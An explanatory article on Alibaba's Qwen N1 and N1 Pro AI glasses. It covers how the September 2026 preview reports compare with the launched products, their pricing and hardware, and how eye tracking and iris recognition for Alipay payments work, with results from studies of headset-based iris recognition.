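# Alibaba's Qwen N1 AI glasses and payment by iris recognition

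## What was shown in Shanghai in September 2026

On 10 September 2026, reporters at a technology conference in Shanghai found an unreleased pair of AI glasses from Qwen, the AI business of the Chinese company Alibaba. AI glasses have a camera, microphones and speakers through which the wearer uses an AI assistant, and some also have a display. Black material covered most of the pair, which was in the exhibition's AI payment area. The surrounding exhibit suggested that the glasses would use iris recognition, which identifies a person by the texture of the coloured ring around the pupil. The wearer could then approve a payment at the till with an iris scan instead of a password or fingerprint.

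Two models, the N1 and the N1 Pro, went on sale in China on 13 October, and only the more expensive N1 Pro has the iris check. The September reports described only one device, and they mixed observation with inference and hearsay.

### The covered frame

Huang Xinyi, a reporter for the financial paper STAR Market Daily, saw the pair on the exhibition floor. The news site Jiemian (界面) published Huang's note at 11:05 that morning as *千问新款AI眼镜首次曝光，支持虹膜支付* (2026), which translates roughly as "Qwen's new AI glasses exposed for the first time, support iris payment". Huang was more careful in the text, writing that the glasses were "apparently" Qwen's, that the covering made it impossible to judge their functions or hardware, and that, going by the exhibit, the new product "may" introduce iris recognition for the first time.

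澎湃新闻's *千问新款AI眼镜首次曝光，或加入虹膜支付能力* (2026), from the Shanghai site known in English as The Paper, appeared forty-seven minutes later. It drops the "apparently", but its lines on the black covering and on iris recognition match Huang's almost word for word. 第一财经's *千问新款AI眼镜首次曝光，或加入虹膜支付能力* (2026), from the business outlet Yicai, relayed that version early in the afternoon. As evidence, the three outlets' reports amount to little more than one observation of a covered frame on a stand. None of them described anyone wearing the glasses or paying with them.

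The inference about the iris was a good one all the same, because Qwen had announced the feature two months earlier. On 17 July, the opening day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, it presented an iris identity check made with Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay. It also said that its new hardware technologies would reach its glasses within the year. 紫牛新闻's *能监测体征、眼动追踪，灵活调用Skill和Agent，千问AI眼镜将升级为智能体眼镜* (2026) gives the rest of the list:

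- eye tracking, which estimates from images of the eye where the wearer is looking
- an always-on system for seeing the surroundings
- a voice assistant that can listen while it speaks
- 3D display and 3D sound
- an optical pulse sensor and a temperature sensor, for readings such as heart rate and blood oxygen

Qwen's main example was about health. The glasses would track the wearer's gaze, blinking and physical state during long hours of reading, judge when the eyes were tired, and suggest a rest.

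After that announcement, an exhibit on iris payment beside a hidden pair of Qwen glasses strongly suggested that the glasses would use it. The Paper mentioned the July event but named only the voice system, eye tracking and body sensing, which made the iris check look newer than it was. The July announcement had not specified which device would get which feature. The 3D display, for example, could not go into glasses without a screen.

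A Sina Tech news flash published at 12:44, 新浪财经's *千问新款AI眼镜“保密式”展出，将加入虹膜支付能力，定价或低* (2026), gave the specifics. Sina Tech had "learned" from an unnamed source that the product was called the N1 and that its false match rate was below one in a million. It had also learned that the glasses could use eye tracking to pick out the payment device in complex surroundings, and that wearing them was enough for an identity check. Staff at the stand said the new pair had no display and might therefore cost less than the S1, Qwen's existing model with a screen.

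These claims are not equally reliable. Staff at the stand should know whether the product has a screen, but they worded their remark about the price as a guess. An error rate has to come from a test, and Sina Tech did not say who had run one, or on whom. Qwen repeated the figure at the October launch, according to 紫牛新闻's *视频｜千问发布 AI 眼镜、AI 耳机三款 Personal Agent 全新硬件* (2026), so it is no longer a rumour, though it is still the maker's own figure.

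In an English report based on an item from the Chinese site IT Home, TechNode wrote that eye tracking could let users verify their identity by looking at a payment terminal. This conflates eye tracking, which determines what the wearer is looking at, with iris recognition, which determines who the wearer is. Glasses can do either without the other, and eye tracking alone does not identify the wearer.

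TechNode also noted that Qwen had not disclosed full specifications, a price or a launch date. Some of these details came out two weeks later, on 24 September, when both models were on show at Apsara, Alibaba's cloud computing conference. 界面新闻's *千问新一代AI眼镜亮相，支持眼动追踪、虹膜支付* (2026) attributed the eye tracking and the iris payment to the N1 Pro. Sina Tech had heard the cheaper model's name together with features of the more expensive N1 Pro, so it is unclear which model lay under the black material on 10 September.

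### The name of the conference

TechNode placed the preview at the "2026 Bund Summit". That is the name of a different event.

The Chinese reports call the event 外滩大会, literally "Bund conference", after Shanghai's riverfront. Its official English name is the Inclusion Conference on the Bund. The 2026 edition ran from 9 to 12 September at the Huangpu World Expo Park, with a main forum, more than 40 smaller forums and a technology exhibition, according to China Daily's *Shanghai's Bund to host AI inclusion conference* (2026). More than 300 exhibitors shared 15,000 square metres of floor space, according to the Beijing News (新京报) in *2026外滩大会探营* (2026). A large area for AI payment is unsurprising because Ant Group is involved in the event and sat on its organising committee in 2025, along with several universities and a Shanghai media group, as Ding (2025) reported in *Fintech conference to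 highlight AI's latest advances*.

The Bund Summit proper (外滩年会) is a finance forum that has met since 2019. The think tank China Finance 40 Forum and Tsinghua University scheduled the 2026 meeting for 19 to 22 October, under the theme "Technology, Geopolitics, and the Global Economy", according to Yicai Global's *2026 Bund Summit to Kick Off in Shanghai on Oct. 19* (2026). The guests listed in 第一财经's *2026外滩年会即将举行* (2026) are mostly former central bankers and finance ministers.

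The mistake is easy to make because the two Chinese names differ by a single character and Tsinghua was also on the organising committee of the 2025 Inclusion Conference. Useful search terms for the original coverage of the glasses are 外滩大会 and "Inclusion Conference".

### Qwen, Alibaba, Ant Group and Alipay

Alibaba uses the name Qwen (千问 in Chinese) for a family of AI models, a consumer app, and the business unit that sells the glasses. The models are general-purpose and can answer questions and interpret images. Alibaba launched the app in November 2025. Alizila, Alibaba's own news site, put the app at 203 million monthly users in February 2026, citing a site that ranks AI products. Alizila also reported that more than 130 million people had used the app to make their first purchase with AI during a Chinese New Year campaign. At the October launch, Song Gang, a vice president of the business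 unit, described AI wearables as Qwen's extension into the physical world.

Alipay began in 2004 as the payment service for Alibaba's shopping sites. It now belongs to Ant Group, a separate company with its own management, although Alibaba took a 33 percent stake in Ant in 2019. Alibaba Cloud still listed Alipay as part of Alibaba's "ecosystem", alongside Alibaba's map, shopping and travel services, when it announced the first glasses.

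The separation was visible at the Bund conference. Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, and Alibaba's chief scientist, Zhou Jingren, sat on a panel with executives from Mastercard and the phone maker OPPO. According to 新浪财经's *2026外滩大会观察* (2026), only Han among the four had ever completed a transaction through an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for a user), and he laughed and said that 25 percent was good enough.

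For a payment with the glasses, Alibaba supplies the device and the assistant, and Ant supplies the payment service. The two companies developed the iris check together through GPASS. This is Ant's software framework for connecting glasses and other wearables to identity checks, payment and other services. Ant released an upgraded GPASS at the conference on 11 September, at a forum where AI glasses and earphones were shown on a catwalk, the Shanghai outlet 上观新闻 reported in *智能终端T台秀来了，AI眼镜、智能体耳机成主角！* (2026). Alipay also announced that it would launch an AI agent for the digital wallet and new ways for sellers to collect money through AI, Huang (2026) reported in *支付宝将推AI钱包智能体*.

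### The earlier glasses, and paying without an iris check

Alibaba's first AI glasses went on sale in November 2025 in two series, under the name Quark, which it also uses for a browser. The S1 starts at 3,799 yuan and has a small display for each eye and swappable batteries that Alibaba says last up to 24 hours in total. The G1 starts at 1,899 yuan, weighs 40 grams and, according to Alibaba Cloud, has the same core hardware as the S1 except for the display. Both take photographs and answer spoken questions. In March 2026, at the Mobile World Congress trade fair in Barcelona, Alibaba renamed the line Qwen Glasses and promised an international version within the year.

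These prices help explain what the staff in Shanghai said. The G1 starts at half the price of the S1, and the main difference between them is the display, so a new pair without a display could well cost less than the S1. It might still cost more than the G1, because sensors that read the eye add to the cost.

Wearers of Qwen glasses could already pay by looking at a payment device. On 9 September, the day before the covered frame appeared, a Beijing News reporter wore a pair on a walking tour from the old Yuyuan quarter to the Bund. At a steamed-bun restaurant, the reporter chose some buns, looked at the blue ring on Alipay's payment device, gave a spoken instruction and confirmed the amount, and the payment went through. *上海开启2026外滩大会，戴上AI眼镜“边走、边看、边问”* (新京报, 2026) describes the whole sequence, which did not include an iris check.

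Visitors could rent glasses for the same tour during the conference, so several people might wear one pair in a week. When a pair is shared, looking at a blue ring cannot confirm that the person giving the instruction is the person whose money will be spent. An iris check is one way to confirm this.

### How an identity check can go wrong

To enrol the owner, an iris recognition system photographs their iris, computes a numerical code from the image and stores it as the iris template. Later, it photographs the wearer's eye, computes a new code and measures how much it differs from the template. Two codes from the same eye never match exactly, because the light changes, an eyelid droops or the glasses slip, so the designers must choose how much difference to allow.

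Glasses with a single enrolled owner need only verification, which compares one person with one stored record. A doorman does this when a woman says she is Ms Li and he compares her face with Ms Li's photograph. If she doesn't give a name and he looks through the photographs of all the residents to find out who she is, that is identification. Identification is harder because every extra photograph is another chance to pick the wrong person.

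An iris recognition system can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a stranger as the registered user, which is called a false match, or reject the registered user, which is called a false non-match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. Chinese reports call this rate 误识率, and Sina Tech put it below one in a million. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that the system wrongly rejects.

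For a given iris recognition system and set of images, reducing false matches increases false non-matches. A system that rejected everyone would have a false match rate of zero, but no legitimate user could get through. The false match rate is therefore little guide to how well a system works without the false non-match rate, which none of the September reports gave. For someone paying with their own glasses, the false non-match rate is the chance of being refused at the till.

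## What went on sale, and which model has the iris check

The N1 Pro has an iris check and eye tracking, which the standard N1 lacks, and its list price is 500 yuan higher. The preview reports of 10 September mentioned only the name N1, so anyone who orders an N1 based on them will get glasses without the iris check.

Alibaba first showed the two models uncovered at Apsara in Hangzhou, where reporters saw them on 23 September. *阿里千问新款AI眼镜N1系列今日亮相，支持4K录制，健康监测能力太强了* (2026), from the Chinese trade site RFID世界网, listed most of the specifications that day, but Alibaba had not yet given a price or weight. Online reservations were already open. Both models went on sale on Taobao, Tmall, JD.com and the video app Douyin on 13 October, the day of a launch event in Hangzhou.

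The reported payment gesture differs between the two events. 徐 (2026), in *视频｜聚焦云栖大会*, wrote from Apsara that the wearer would pay with a blink. 吕 (2026), in *千问三款AI硬件开售，眼镜、耳机“物理助攻”Personal Agent*, reported a nod at the launch three weeks later. Either the first description was imprecise or Qwen changed the gesture in between.

### The preview claims, checked

TechNode's *Alibaba Qwen previews N1 AI glasses with iris recognition and no display* (2026) reported in English the main claims made on 10 September. The table compares those claims with the two products.

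| Claim on 10 September | N1 | N1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses are called N1 | Yes | Sold as N1 Pro |
| They have no display | Correct | Correct |
| They use iris recognition | No | Yes |
| They track the eyes | No | Yes |
| The false match rate is below one in a million | Does not apply | Qwen gave the same figure at the launch |
| They could cost less than the S1 | They do | They do |

Most of the preview was right about the N1 Pro. For the N1, the two claims that mattered most were wrong.

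The S1 can put navigation prompts and information cards in the wearer's field of view, as Gabbie Fu described on Alizila. The N1 models can't, because they have no display. The wearer controls both N1 models by voice, and the Pro also by gaze, according to 송 (2026) in *알리바바 큐원 N1 안경, 메타와 비슷한 가격에 50MP 카메라 달고 화면은 뺐다*, the Korean site Wikitree's comparison of the launch reports.

Of the technologies Qwen announced in July, both models have the always-on system for seeing the surroundings, but only the Pro has eye tracking, the iris check, the pulse sensor and the temperature sensor.

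### Camera, chips and battery

The N1 and the N1 Pro have the same camera, chips and battery design. The most detailed account is 凤凰网's *阿里千问上新AI眼镜！实测用眼睛 “硬控”，2218元起* (2026), written by the technology site Zhidongxi (智东西) after using the N1 Pro for a week.

The camera has a 50-megapixel sensor and records 4K video, at 30 frames a second according to RFID世界网. Its lens has one glass element, which limits the loss of focus as the temperature changes, and five plastic ones, which save weight. The glasses capture and compress the raw image, the phone enhances it, and Alibaba's servers can improve it further. Zhidongxi found one flaw in the "live photos", which add a short moving clip to a still picture. The clip starts only after the wearer takes the photograph, which is not quite how phones do it.

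Three chips divide the computing:

- **Snapdragon AR1**, from the American company Qualcomm, does the heavy image processing and other complex computation.
- **BES2800**, from the Chinese company Bestechnic, handles Bluetooth, sound and other routine tasks.
- **HX6538**, from the Taiwanese company Himax, interprets the surroundings at very low power.

The third chip makes the always-on system practical. Himax says it runs on 5 milliwatts. It looks for people and events and wakes the main system only when it detects something relevant, so the main system can stay off most of the time. If the wearer turns this sensing on, the chip processes black-and-white camera images on the glasses, separately from ordinary photography. The glasses can then start taking notes when the wearer enters a meeting, or give the gate and departure time at a railway station.

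The always-on system on both models senses the wearer's surroundings, not the wearer's eyes, so an advertisement for an N1 that "sees" or "perceives" doesn't show that the model has an iris check.

Each pair has two batteries, one in each temple (the arm that runs back to the ear). The wearer can replace the right-hand one without taking the glasses off or interrupting what they are doing, presumably because the other battery briefly takes over. The removable battery holds 272 mAh, and a portable battery case adds 700 mAh. Alibaba estimates nine hours of mixed use for the N1 and eight for the N1 Pro, but a day of filming in 4K would probably drain the batteries sooner.

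The weight is less certain. *阿里的秘密藏在40g里* (2026), from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives about 40 grams for the pair its reporter tried at Alibaba's campus but does not name the model. Alibaba gave the same weight for the older G1. The Pro has a camera module and sensors that the N1 lacks, so it may be slightly heavier. Zhidongxi found the Pro fairly comfortable, with its weight split evenly between front and back and no obvious sagging.

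### What the Pro adds

The main addition is a small camera module that tracks the wearer's eyes so the assistant can identify which object or line of text they are asking about. For example, the wearer can look at a dish on a foreign-language menu and ask what it is. The wearer can also set blinks as shortcuts for actions such as taking a photograph or skipping to the next song. The same module reads the iris to approve payments through Alipay. Song, citing the American site eWeek, adds that the iris check works only with Alipay services that support it.

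The iris check needs this module, so a software update could not add the check to the standard N1. The standard N1 has the same Qualcomm chip, whose security functions the check uses, but it has no camera pointed at the eye. Its owners can still pay through the glasses without an iris check, as owners of earlier Qwen models could.

The Pro also has two health sensors. An optical sensor in the nose pad measures heart rate and blood oxygen from changes in light at the skin, and a sensor in the bridge measures skin temperature without touching it. RFID世界网 lists further readings, including stress, neck strain and eye health, which the glasses must estimate from other measurements. According to launch material, AI would interpret the results at the level of a "chief physician". eWeek found no published clinical validation, so the readings are no substitute for those from a medical device.

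RFID世界网 attributes the Pro's shorter battery life to its eye-tracking and health modules. The Pro runs for about an hour less and costs 500 yuan more at list price, or 382 yuan more at the launch discount.

### Two sets of list prices

The launch reports give different pre-discount prices for the glasses. The Chinese site IT Home, in a report republished as 凤凰网's *阿里千问N1系列AI眼镜发布* (2026), gave 2,899 yuan for the N1 and 3,399 for the N1 Pro. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen N1 AI glasses with swappable batteries* (2026) repeats IT Home's prices. Bloomberg's report, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils AI Glasses in Expanding Push into Gadgets* (2026), gave 2,999 and 3,499. 송 also found the higher prices in eWeek, which had taken them from launch material by Qualcomm's Chinese branch.

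All sides agree on the discounted prices, which start at 2,218 yuan for the N1 and 2,600 for the N1 Pro. Chinese reports explain the reduction as a national subsidy combined with a limited-time offer. The subsidy has covered smart glasses since the start of 2026 and pays 15 percent of the sale price, up to 500 yuan per item, according to 吕. The reports do not give the size of the limited-time offer, but a 10 percent discount before the subsidy fits both models to the yuan:

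- N1: 2,899 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 2,218
- N1 Pro: 3,399 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 2,600

The two reductions combine to 23.5 percent. If this reading is right, a buyer who could not claim the subsidy would have paid about 2,609 yuan for the N1 or 3,059 yuan for the Pro.

The same calculation helps with the disagreement over list prices. If the list prices were 2,999 and 3,499 yuan, the offer would have to take 390 yuan off one model and 440 off the other, which is neither the same amount nor the same percentage. Shops therefore probably applied the offer to the lower prices. The higher prices may be the official ones, which shops had already cut by 100 yuan. That would explain why the gap is exactly 100 yuan for both models, but this is a guess.

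Each model also comes in a set with longer battery life, listed at 3,297 yuan for the N1 and 3,797 for the Pro. After discounts, the N1 set cost 2,446 yuan. The Pro set cost 2,829 according to IT Home and 2,827 according to 吕. A 10 percent offer would have left the N1 set at 2,522 yuan, so the discount on these sets must have been larger. At the launch, the longer battery life cost a little under 230 yuan extra.

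### Cheaper than the S1

The staff in Shanghai guessed that the new glasses might cost less than the S1, and both models did. The comparison needs care because Alibaba has sold two versions of the S1 and reports often quote only a discounted price.

The first version went on pre-order in October 2025 under the Quark name. The Decoder's *Alibaba unveils Quark AI Glasses and a new AI Chat Assistant* gave its starting price as 4,699 yuan. Pre-order prices were lower, at 3,699 yuan for members and 3,999 yuan for everyone else, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches preorders for its first in house AI glasses* (2025). It went on sale that November at a discounted price of 3,799 yuan. A second version followed in April 2026 under the Qwen name, at 3,499 yuan after subsidies and discounts, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches second Qwen AI glasses S1* (2026).

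| Price in yuan | S1 | N1 | N1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | 4,699 (October 2025) | 2,899 or 2,999 | 3,399 or 3,499 |
| After discounts | 3,799 (November 2025); 3,499 (April 2026) | 2,218 | 2,600 |

At list price, the N1 Pro costs at least 1,200 yuan less than the first S1, and the N1 at least 1,700 yuan less. After discounts, the Pro is 899 yuan cheaper than the S1 of April 2026, and the N1 is 1,281 yuan cheaper. The first S1's November 2025 price predates the national subsidy for smart glasses, but even the maximum subsidy of 500 yuan would have lowered it only to 3,299 yuan, well above the price of the Pro.

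Comparing one model's list price with another's discounted price is misleading. The N1 Pro's list price, which Bloomberg gives as 3,499 yuan, is the same as the April S1's discounted price, so the two look equally expensive. Comparing the N1's discounted price with the first S1's list price makes the N1 look less than half as expensive.

The G1 is a closer comparison because it has no display either. CnTechPost lists the Qwen G1, released in March 2026, at 2,899 yuan, the same price IT Home gives for the N1. But the G1 had a larger launch discount. Alibaba Cloud advertised it from 1,997 yuan, 221 yuan less than the N1 and 603 less than the N1 Pro. Someone who wants a camera and a voice assistant but not the iris check may find the older model enough.

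### After the launch

The prices were still the same on 22 October, when *Nowe okulary Alibaba* (2026), an article on Wiedza o Chinach, a Polish news site about China, reported on the sale. The discounted prices depend on a temporary offer, so they may have risen since then even if the list price has not changed.

At launch, the N1 models were on sale only in China. Alibaba said in March, seven months before these models went on sale, that it planned to release an international version of Qwen Glasses in 2026, but it did not say that version would include an iris check. By early December, there was no publicly known overseas release, recall or software update for the N1 models.

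Alibaba has previously added functions to glasses it had already sold. In April 2026, an update connected the existing Qwen glasses to Alipay and to Taobao's instant-delivery service, so wearers could use voice commands to order food, pay for parking and top up a phone. N1 owners can reasonably expect similar additions.

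## How the glasses track the eye and match an iris

The N1 Pro uses the same eye-facing camera module for eye tracking and for the iris check. Eye tracking needs the position of the pupil many times a second, but a fairly coarse picture is enough. The iris check needs only an occasional picture, but it must be sharp enough to show the fine texture of the iris, so glasses that track an eye well may still be poor at recognising it.

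The eye-tracking system comes from JIIOV Technology (极豪科技), a supplier that has applied for a Hong Kong stock listing. JIIOV mainly makes fingerprint sensors. Phone products brought in 90.9 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to 经济参考报's *连亏三年负债高企 极豪科技冲刺港股IPO* (2026). Glasses are a newer line. A promotional release from July, JCN Newswire's *极豪科技赴港IPO* (2026), lists Xiaomi and Honor among four companies that had validated JIIOV's technology for glasses, with some of the work in trial production.

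The launch reports credit JIIOV with the eye tracking but not with the iris check, which Qwen developed with Ant Group. JIIOV's accuracy figures are for gaze tracking and don't measure how reliably the glasses recognise their owner.

### Working out where the wearer is looking

Most eye trackers light the eye with infrared, which the wearer cannot see. In the camera's picture, the pupil is a dark disc, and the lamp leaves a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves further across the picture than the reflection does, so the offset between them shows which way the eye is pointing. If the glasses slip slightly, the pupil and the reflection shift together, so the offset changes less than either position does.

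Eyes differ in size and curvature, so the same offset can correspond to different gaze directions in different people. To calibrate a conventional tracker, the user looks at several points in known positions, and the software fits a formula that converts that person's offsets into directions. With glasses, the software must also find the same direction in the outward-facing camera's picture to tell, for example, which dish on a menu the wearer means.

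JIIOV's own gaze estimation is entirely AI-driven, according to 定焦One's *千问新一代AI硬件发布，搭载极豪科技眼动交互方案* (2026), republished by the portal Sina. This suggests a neural network trained to estimate gaze from pictures of eyes, perhaps without measuring the pupil and the reflection separately. JIIOV says the method adapts to different people, ways of wearing the glasses and changing light, but it has not said whether a new owner must calibrate the glasses first. The company also says it cuts the computing needs of such networks about a thousandfold so that they can run on small, low-power chips.

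The camera module measures less than 1.7 mm "on one side" (单边尺寸). The Chinese phrase could refer to one edge of the module or to the module on one side of the frame. Skarredghost (2026), in *Alibaba N1 Pro brings eye tracking to smartglasses*, took it to mean a 1.7 mm camera for each eye. That would fit Alibaba's statement that the iris check corrects for the position of both eyes, but the number of cameras is unconfirmed. Either way, the module's tiny size helps to hide it in a spectacle frame. A small lens also gathers less light and usually resolves less detail, which matters more for the iris check than for tracking.

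### What one degree covers

Alibaba and JIIOV give the accuracy as within 1 degree in the central area of view. The distance this covers grows with the distance to the object:

- at 50 cm, 50 × tan 1° = 0.9 cm
- at 2 m, 200 × tan 1° = 3.5 cm

At two metres, the estimated gaze point could be 3.5 cm off in any direction. That is accurate enough to pick out a payment device on a counter, provided nothing similar is right beside it.

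Tracking is harder when the wearer is reading. The supplier says the glasses can identify which word on a foreign menu the wearer is looking at. At 40 cm, a comfortable reading distance, 1 degree corresponds to 0.7 cm on the page, while lines of ordinary 12-point print are about 0.5 cm apart. An error at the limit of the stated range would therefore place the wearer's gaze on the wrong line. Menus often have larger type and wider spacing, and the usual error may be well below 1 degree, so the claim is plausible for many menus but less so for the small print on a medicine box.

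Neither company has said whether the 1-degree figure is an average or a maximum, or how large the error becomes towards the edge of view. Skarredghost, who had not tried the N1 Pro, reported that reviewers at a Chinese site who had tried it found that the tracking still made some mistakes but could usually tell apart objects close together.

The other stated figure is the range of light, from 0 to 100,000 lux. Zero is complete darkness, where the infrared lamp provides all the light the camera needs, and 100,000 lux is about as bright as direct midday sun. Sunlight is harder to handle because it makes people squint and contains infrared, which can drown out the lamp. In the July release, JIIOV said its outdoor accuracy was more than 60 percent higher than that of conventional optical tracking, but JCN Newswire gives no baseline in degrees, so the percentage is of little use to a buyer.

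Both figures are for eye tracking. Alibaba has not said what range of light the iris check works in, and it may not work in full sun even though the tracking does.

### Turning an iris into a code

The N1 Pro's own matching algorithm is unpublished. The best guide to what such an algorithm has to do is the classic method of John Daugman, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, who described it in 1993. Software based on his method still serves as a standard of comparison, for example in *Smartphone-based iris recognition through high-quality visible-spectrum iris image capture* (2025). It has six steps:

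1. A camera photographs the eye in near-infrared light. Dark brown irises look almost uniform in visible light, but near-infrared light brings out their texture.
2. The software finds the iris by tracing its inner edge, at the pupil, and its outer edge, at the white of the eye.
3. It marks every place where an eyelid, an eyelash or a reflection hides the iris. These marks form a mask, and the comparison will skip whatever lies under it.
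4. It unwraps the ring into a rectangular strip, as if someone had cut the ring at one point and straightened it out. The strip has the same height whether the pupil is wide or narrow, so pictures taken in different light remain comparable.
5. It passes filters over the strip. Each filter is a short ripple, and the software records how the light and dark texture lines up with that ripple. It keeps only the signs of the results, as ones and zeros. Daugman's original code had 2,048 of these bits.
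6. It compares the new code with the stored template by counting the bits that differ.

Each bit summarises a small region of the iris, and the regions overlap. No single bit corresponds to a feature that a person could point out in a photograph.

The count in the last step gives the Hamming distance, the share of usable bits that differ between two codes. If A and B are the codes, and P and Q mark the bits that are visible in each, then

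HD = ‖(A ⊕ B) ∩ P ∩ Q‖ ÷ ‖P ∩ Q‖

The symbol ⊕ marks the positions where A and B differ, ∩ keeps only those visible in both pictures, and the double bars stand for the number of positions left. Identical codes have a distance of 0. If 1,500 bits are visible in both pictures and 300 of them differ, the distance is 300 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2.

Before counting, the software must line up the two codes. An eye can rotate in its socket by almost 15 degrees either way, and a tilted head or camera adds to that. This rotation slides the unwrapped strip sideways, so the software compares the codes at several shifts and keeps the smallest distance.

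The University of Cambridge's *Quick Primer* on Daugman's method gives an example with two eight-bit codes, 11000100 and 01101110. They differ in four places, a distance of 0.5. If the second code moves one place to the left, with its first bit going round to the end, it becomes 11011100. The codes then differ in only two places, a distance of 0.25. With codes this short, a shift can make two unrelated eyes look alike by chance. Real codes are long enough to make that much less likely, but each extra shift still raises the chance of a false match.

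Glasses have a small advantage here because they tilt with the wearer's head, so a tilted head matters less than it would in front of a camera on a wall. The eye's own rotation and a crooked frame still matter.

### Where the threshold has to be

The system accepts the wearer if the distance is below a chosen threshold. Daugman's statistics show which threshold gives a particular false match rate.

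For two different eyes, any pair of bits is as likely to agree as to disagree, so the distance averages 0.5. If all 2,048 bits were independent, it would hardly ever stray from that average. They are not independent, because neighbouring parts of an iris resemble each other and the filters overlap. Daugman found that distances between different eyes behave like the share of heads in 249 tosses of a fair coin, as the University of Cambridge sets out on a page about the method. In statistical terms, the comparison has 249 degrees of freedom. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is then

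√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 249) = 0.032

Suppose the designers want one false match in a million. In a bell-shaped distribution, one result in a million falls more than 4.75 standard deviations below the average. The threshold is therefore about

0.5 − 4.75 × 0.0317 = 0.35

An exact coin-toss calculation gives nearly the same answer. The chance of 86 heads or fewer in 249 tosses is about 0.6 in a million, and the chance of 87 or fewer is about 1.2 in a million. The limit lies between them, and 87 ÷ 249 is 0.349.

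That calculation assumes a single alignment. If the software tries seven tilts and keeps the best, a stranger has seven chances, so each one must be about seven times less likely to succeed. A probability of one in seven million corresponds to 5.13 standard deviations below the average, so the threshold drops to about 0.34.

Such a threshold leaves a lot of room for imperfect pictures, since the owner gets through even if a third of the visible bits have changed since enrolment. At a threshold of 0.30, the probability of a false match is only one in a billion, according to the University of Cambridge primer. Tightening the threshold from 0.34 to 0.30 thus makes false matches about a thousand times rarer, but the system also refuses the owner more often.

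But the figure of 249 came from particular cameras and pictures. *Iris Recognition* (2020), a study of how the degrees of freedom depend on the image, found at least 536 in one set of pictures and only 123 after reducing their resolution. With 123 degrees of freedom, the distances between strangers' irises spread more widely, so a false match rate of one in a million needs a threshold of about 0.29. Keeping the threshold at 0.35 would give about one false match in 2,000.

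Nobody can work out the N1 Pro's false match rate from a textbook threshold. Its maker would have to measure how much iris images from many different people differ when taken with this camera. Qwen has not published its threshold, and the system may not use a Hamming distance at all, since many newer systems compare the outputs of a neural network. Whether testing has proven the stated rate of less than one in a million is a separate question.

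### Why glasses are a hard place for it

At a border gate, the traveller stands still and looks straight into the camera. A camera in a spectacle frame would block the view if it sat in front of the pupil, so it photographs the eye from the side or from below, at very close range. From there a round iris appears as an ellipse, with its texture stretched unevenly. *Deep Neural Network and Data Augmentation Methodology for off-axis iris segmentation (2019)* explains that this is a problem for Daugman's sequence of steps because, if the software traces the edge of the iris wrongly, the error carries through to the code and then to the comparison.

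The angle also keeps changing as the glasses slide down the nose, the wearer pushes them back up, and the eye moves. When the wearer looks down, the upper lid and lashes can cover part of the iris. Spectacle lenses reflect infrared light, sunlight comes in around the open frame, and walking shakes the camera. JIIOV says it keeps improving its eye tracking to handle lens reflections and shaking while walking. Both problems also affect the iris check, and a blurred picture harms it more than it harms eye tracking.

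Alibaba described two countermeasures at the launch, 凤凰网 reported. The first combines iris features from several frames of live video. A lash or a reflection may hide different parts of the iris in different frames, so several frames together can show more than any single one. Comparing each frame separately and accepting the best result would give a stranger more chances to match, just as extra tilts do. Merging the features first and comparing once avoids most of this problem. Alibaba calls the step "fusion" (融合), which suggests it takes this approach.

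The second measure is to correct for the position of both eyes in space. This addresses the angle, which extra frames cannot fix if the wearer keeps looking in the same direction. Alibaba has not said how much either measure reduces errors.

### Tests with cameras in headsets

Researchers have tested iris recognition in virtual-reality and augmented-reality headsets, which have similar cameras beside the eye. *On Benchmarking Iris Recognition within a Head-mounted Display for AR/VR Applications* (2020), an early example by Fadi Boutros and colleagues, used headset cameras meant for gaze tracking. The N1 Pro similarly uses one module for gaze tracking and iris recognition. Boutros and colleagues compared three hand-designed methods with four neural networks. They also proposed a quality score based on how much of the iris is visible, which a device could use to discard bad frames before matching.

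*ImmerIris* (Mi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, in which the researchers photographed the eyes of 546 volunteers with cameras mounted at the side of a Skyworth headset. As a volunteer looked at each of nine points, the headset took five pictures of each eye at each of 11 levels of screen brightness, for a total of 990 pictures per person. The researchers trained the recognition software on 380 of the volunteers and tested it only on the other 166.

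On an older collection of conventional iris pictures, a version of Daugman's method rejected the right person in 5.2 percent of comparisons, with the threshold set to allow one false match in 100,000. On headset pictures with no restriction on gaze or quality, it rejected the right person in 85 percent. Neural networks trained on the conventional pictures did worse, at 91 to 94 percent. Software for glasses therefore needs training on pictures from similar cameras.

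Mi and colleagues put much of the blame on the unwrapping step, which depends on an accurate outline of the iris. That outline is hard to get from the side. Their method skips the step. It cuts a square around the iris, including a little of the surrounding eye, and passes it to the kind of neural network used for face recognition. The table gives this method's false non-match rates, again with one false match allowed in 100,000 comparisons. In the column for both eyes, the system accepts a person only if both match.

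| Pictures compared | One eye (left) | Both eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Same gaze point, clear pictures | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Same gaze point, lids or lashes in the way | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| Same gaze point, dim and bright screen | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| Same gaze point, any quality | 15.2% | 10.6% |
| Different gaze points, clear pictures | 45.0% | 23.4% |
| Any gaze point, any quality | 52.0% | 40.5% |

Gaze direction raises the rejection rate by far the most. When the person looks at different points in two clear pictures, the one-eye rate rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. Lashes and changes in light add a few percentage points at most, and the slightly lower rate for covered eyes in the last column probably reflects a different selection of pictures. Dropping the unwrapping step helped little with gaze, as the same network with unwrapping rejected 46.6 percent. It helped much more with changes in light, where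 the rate fell from 20.8 to 9.8 percent.

These figures do not predict how well the N1 Pro will perform, because each comparison used only one picture of an eye, or one pair for both eyes. The glasses combine several frames and can presumably try again after a failure. Alibaba could also store codes for several gaze directions at enrolment, or ask the wearer to look at a particular point.

In other respects the test conditions were easier than those on a street. A headset shuts out the sun and sits more firmly than glasses. The volunteers were all Asian adults aged 20 to 40, so the results may not hold for older people, whose eyelids often cover more of the iris. Before testing, the researchers also removed 40,749 pictures, 7.5 percent of the total, that were plainly unusable or in which the software could not find an iris, whereas glasses would have to retake such pictures.

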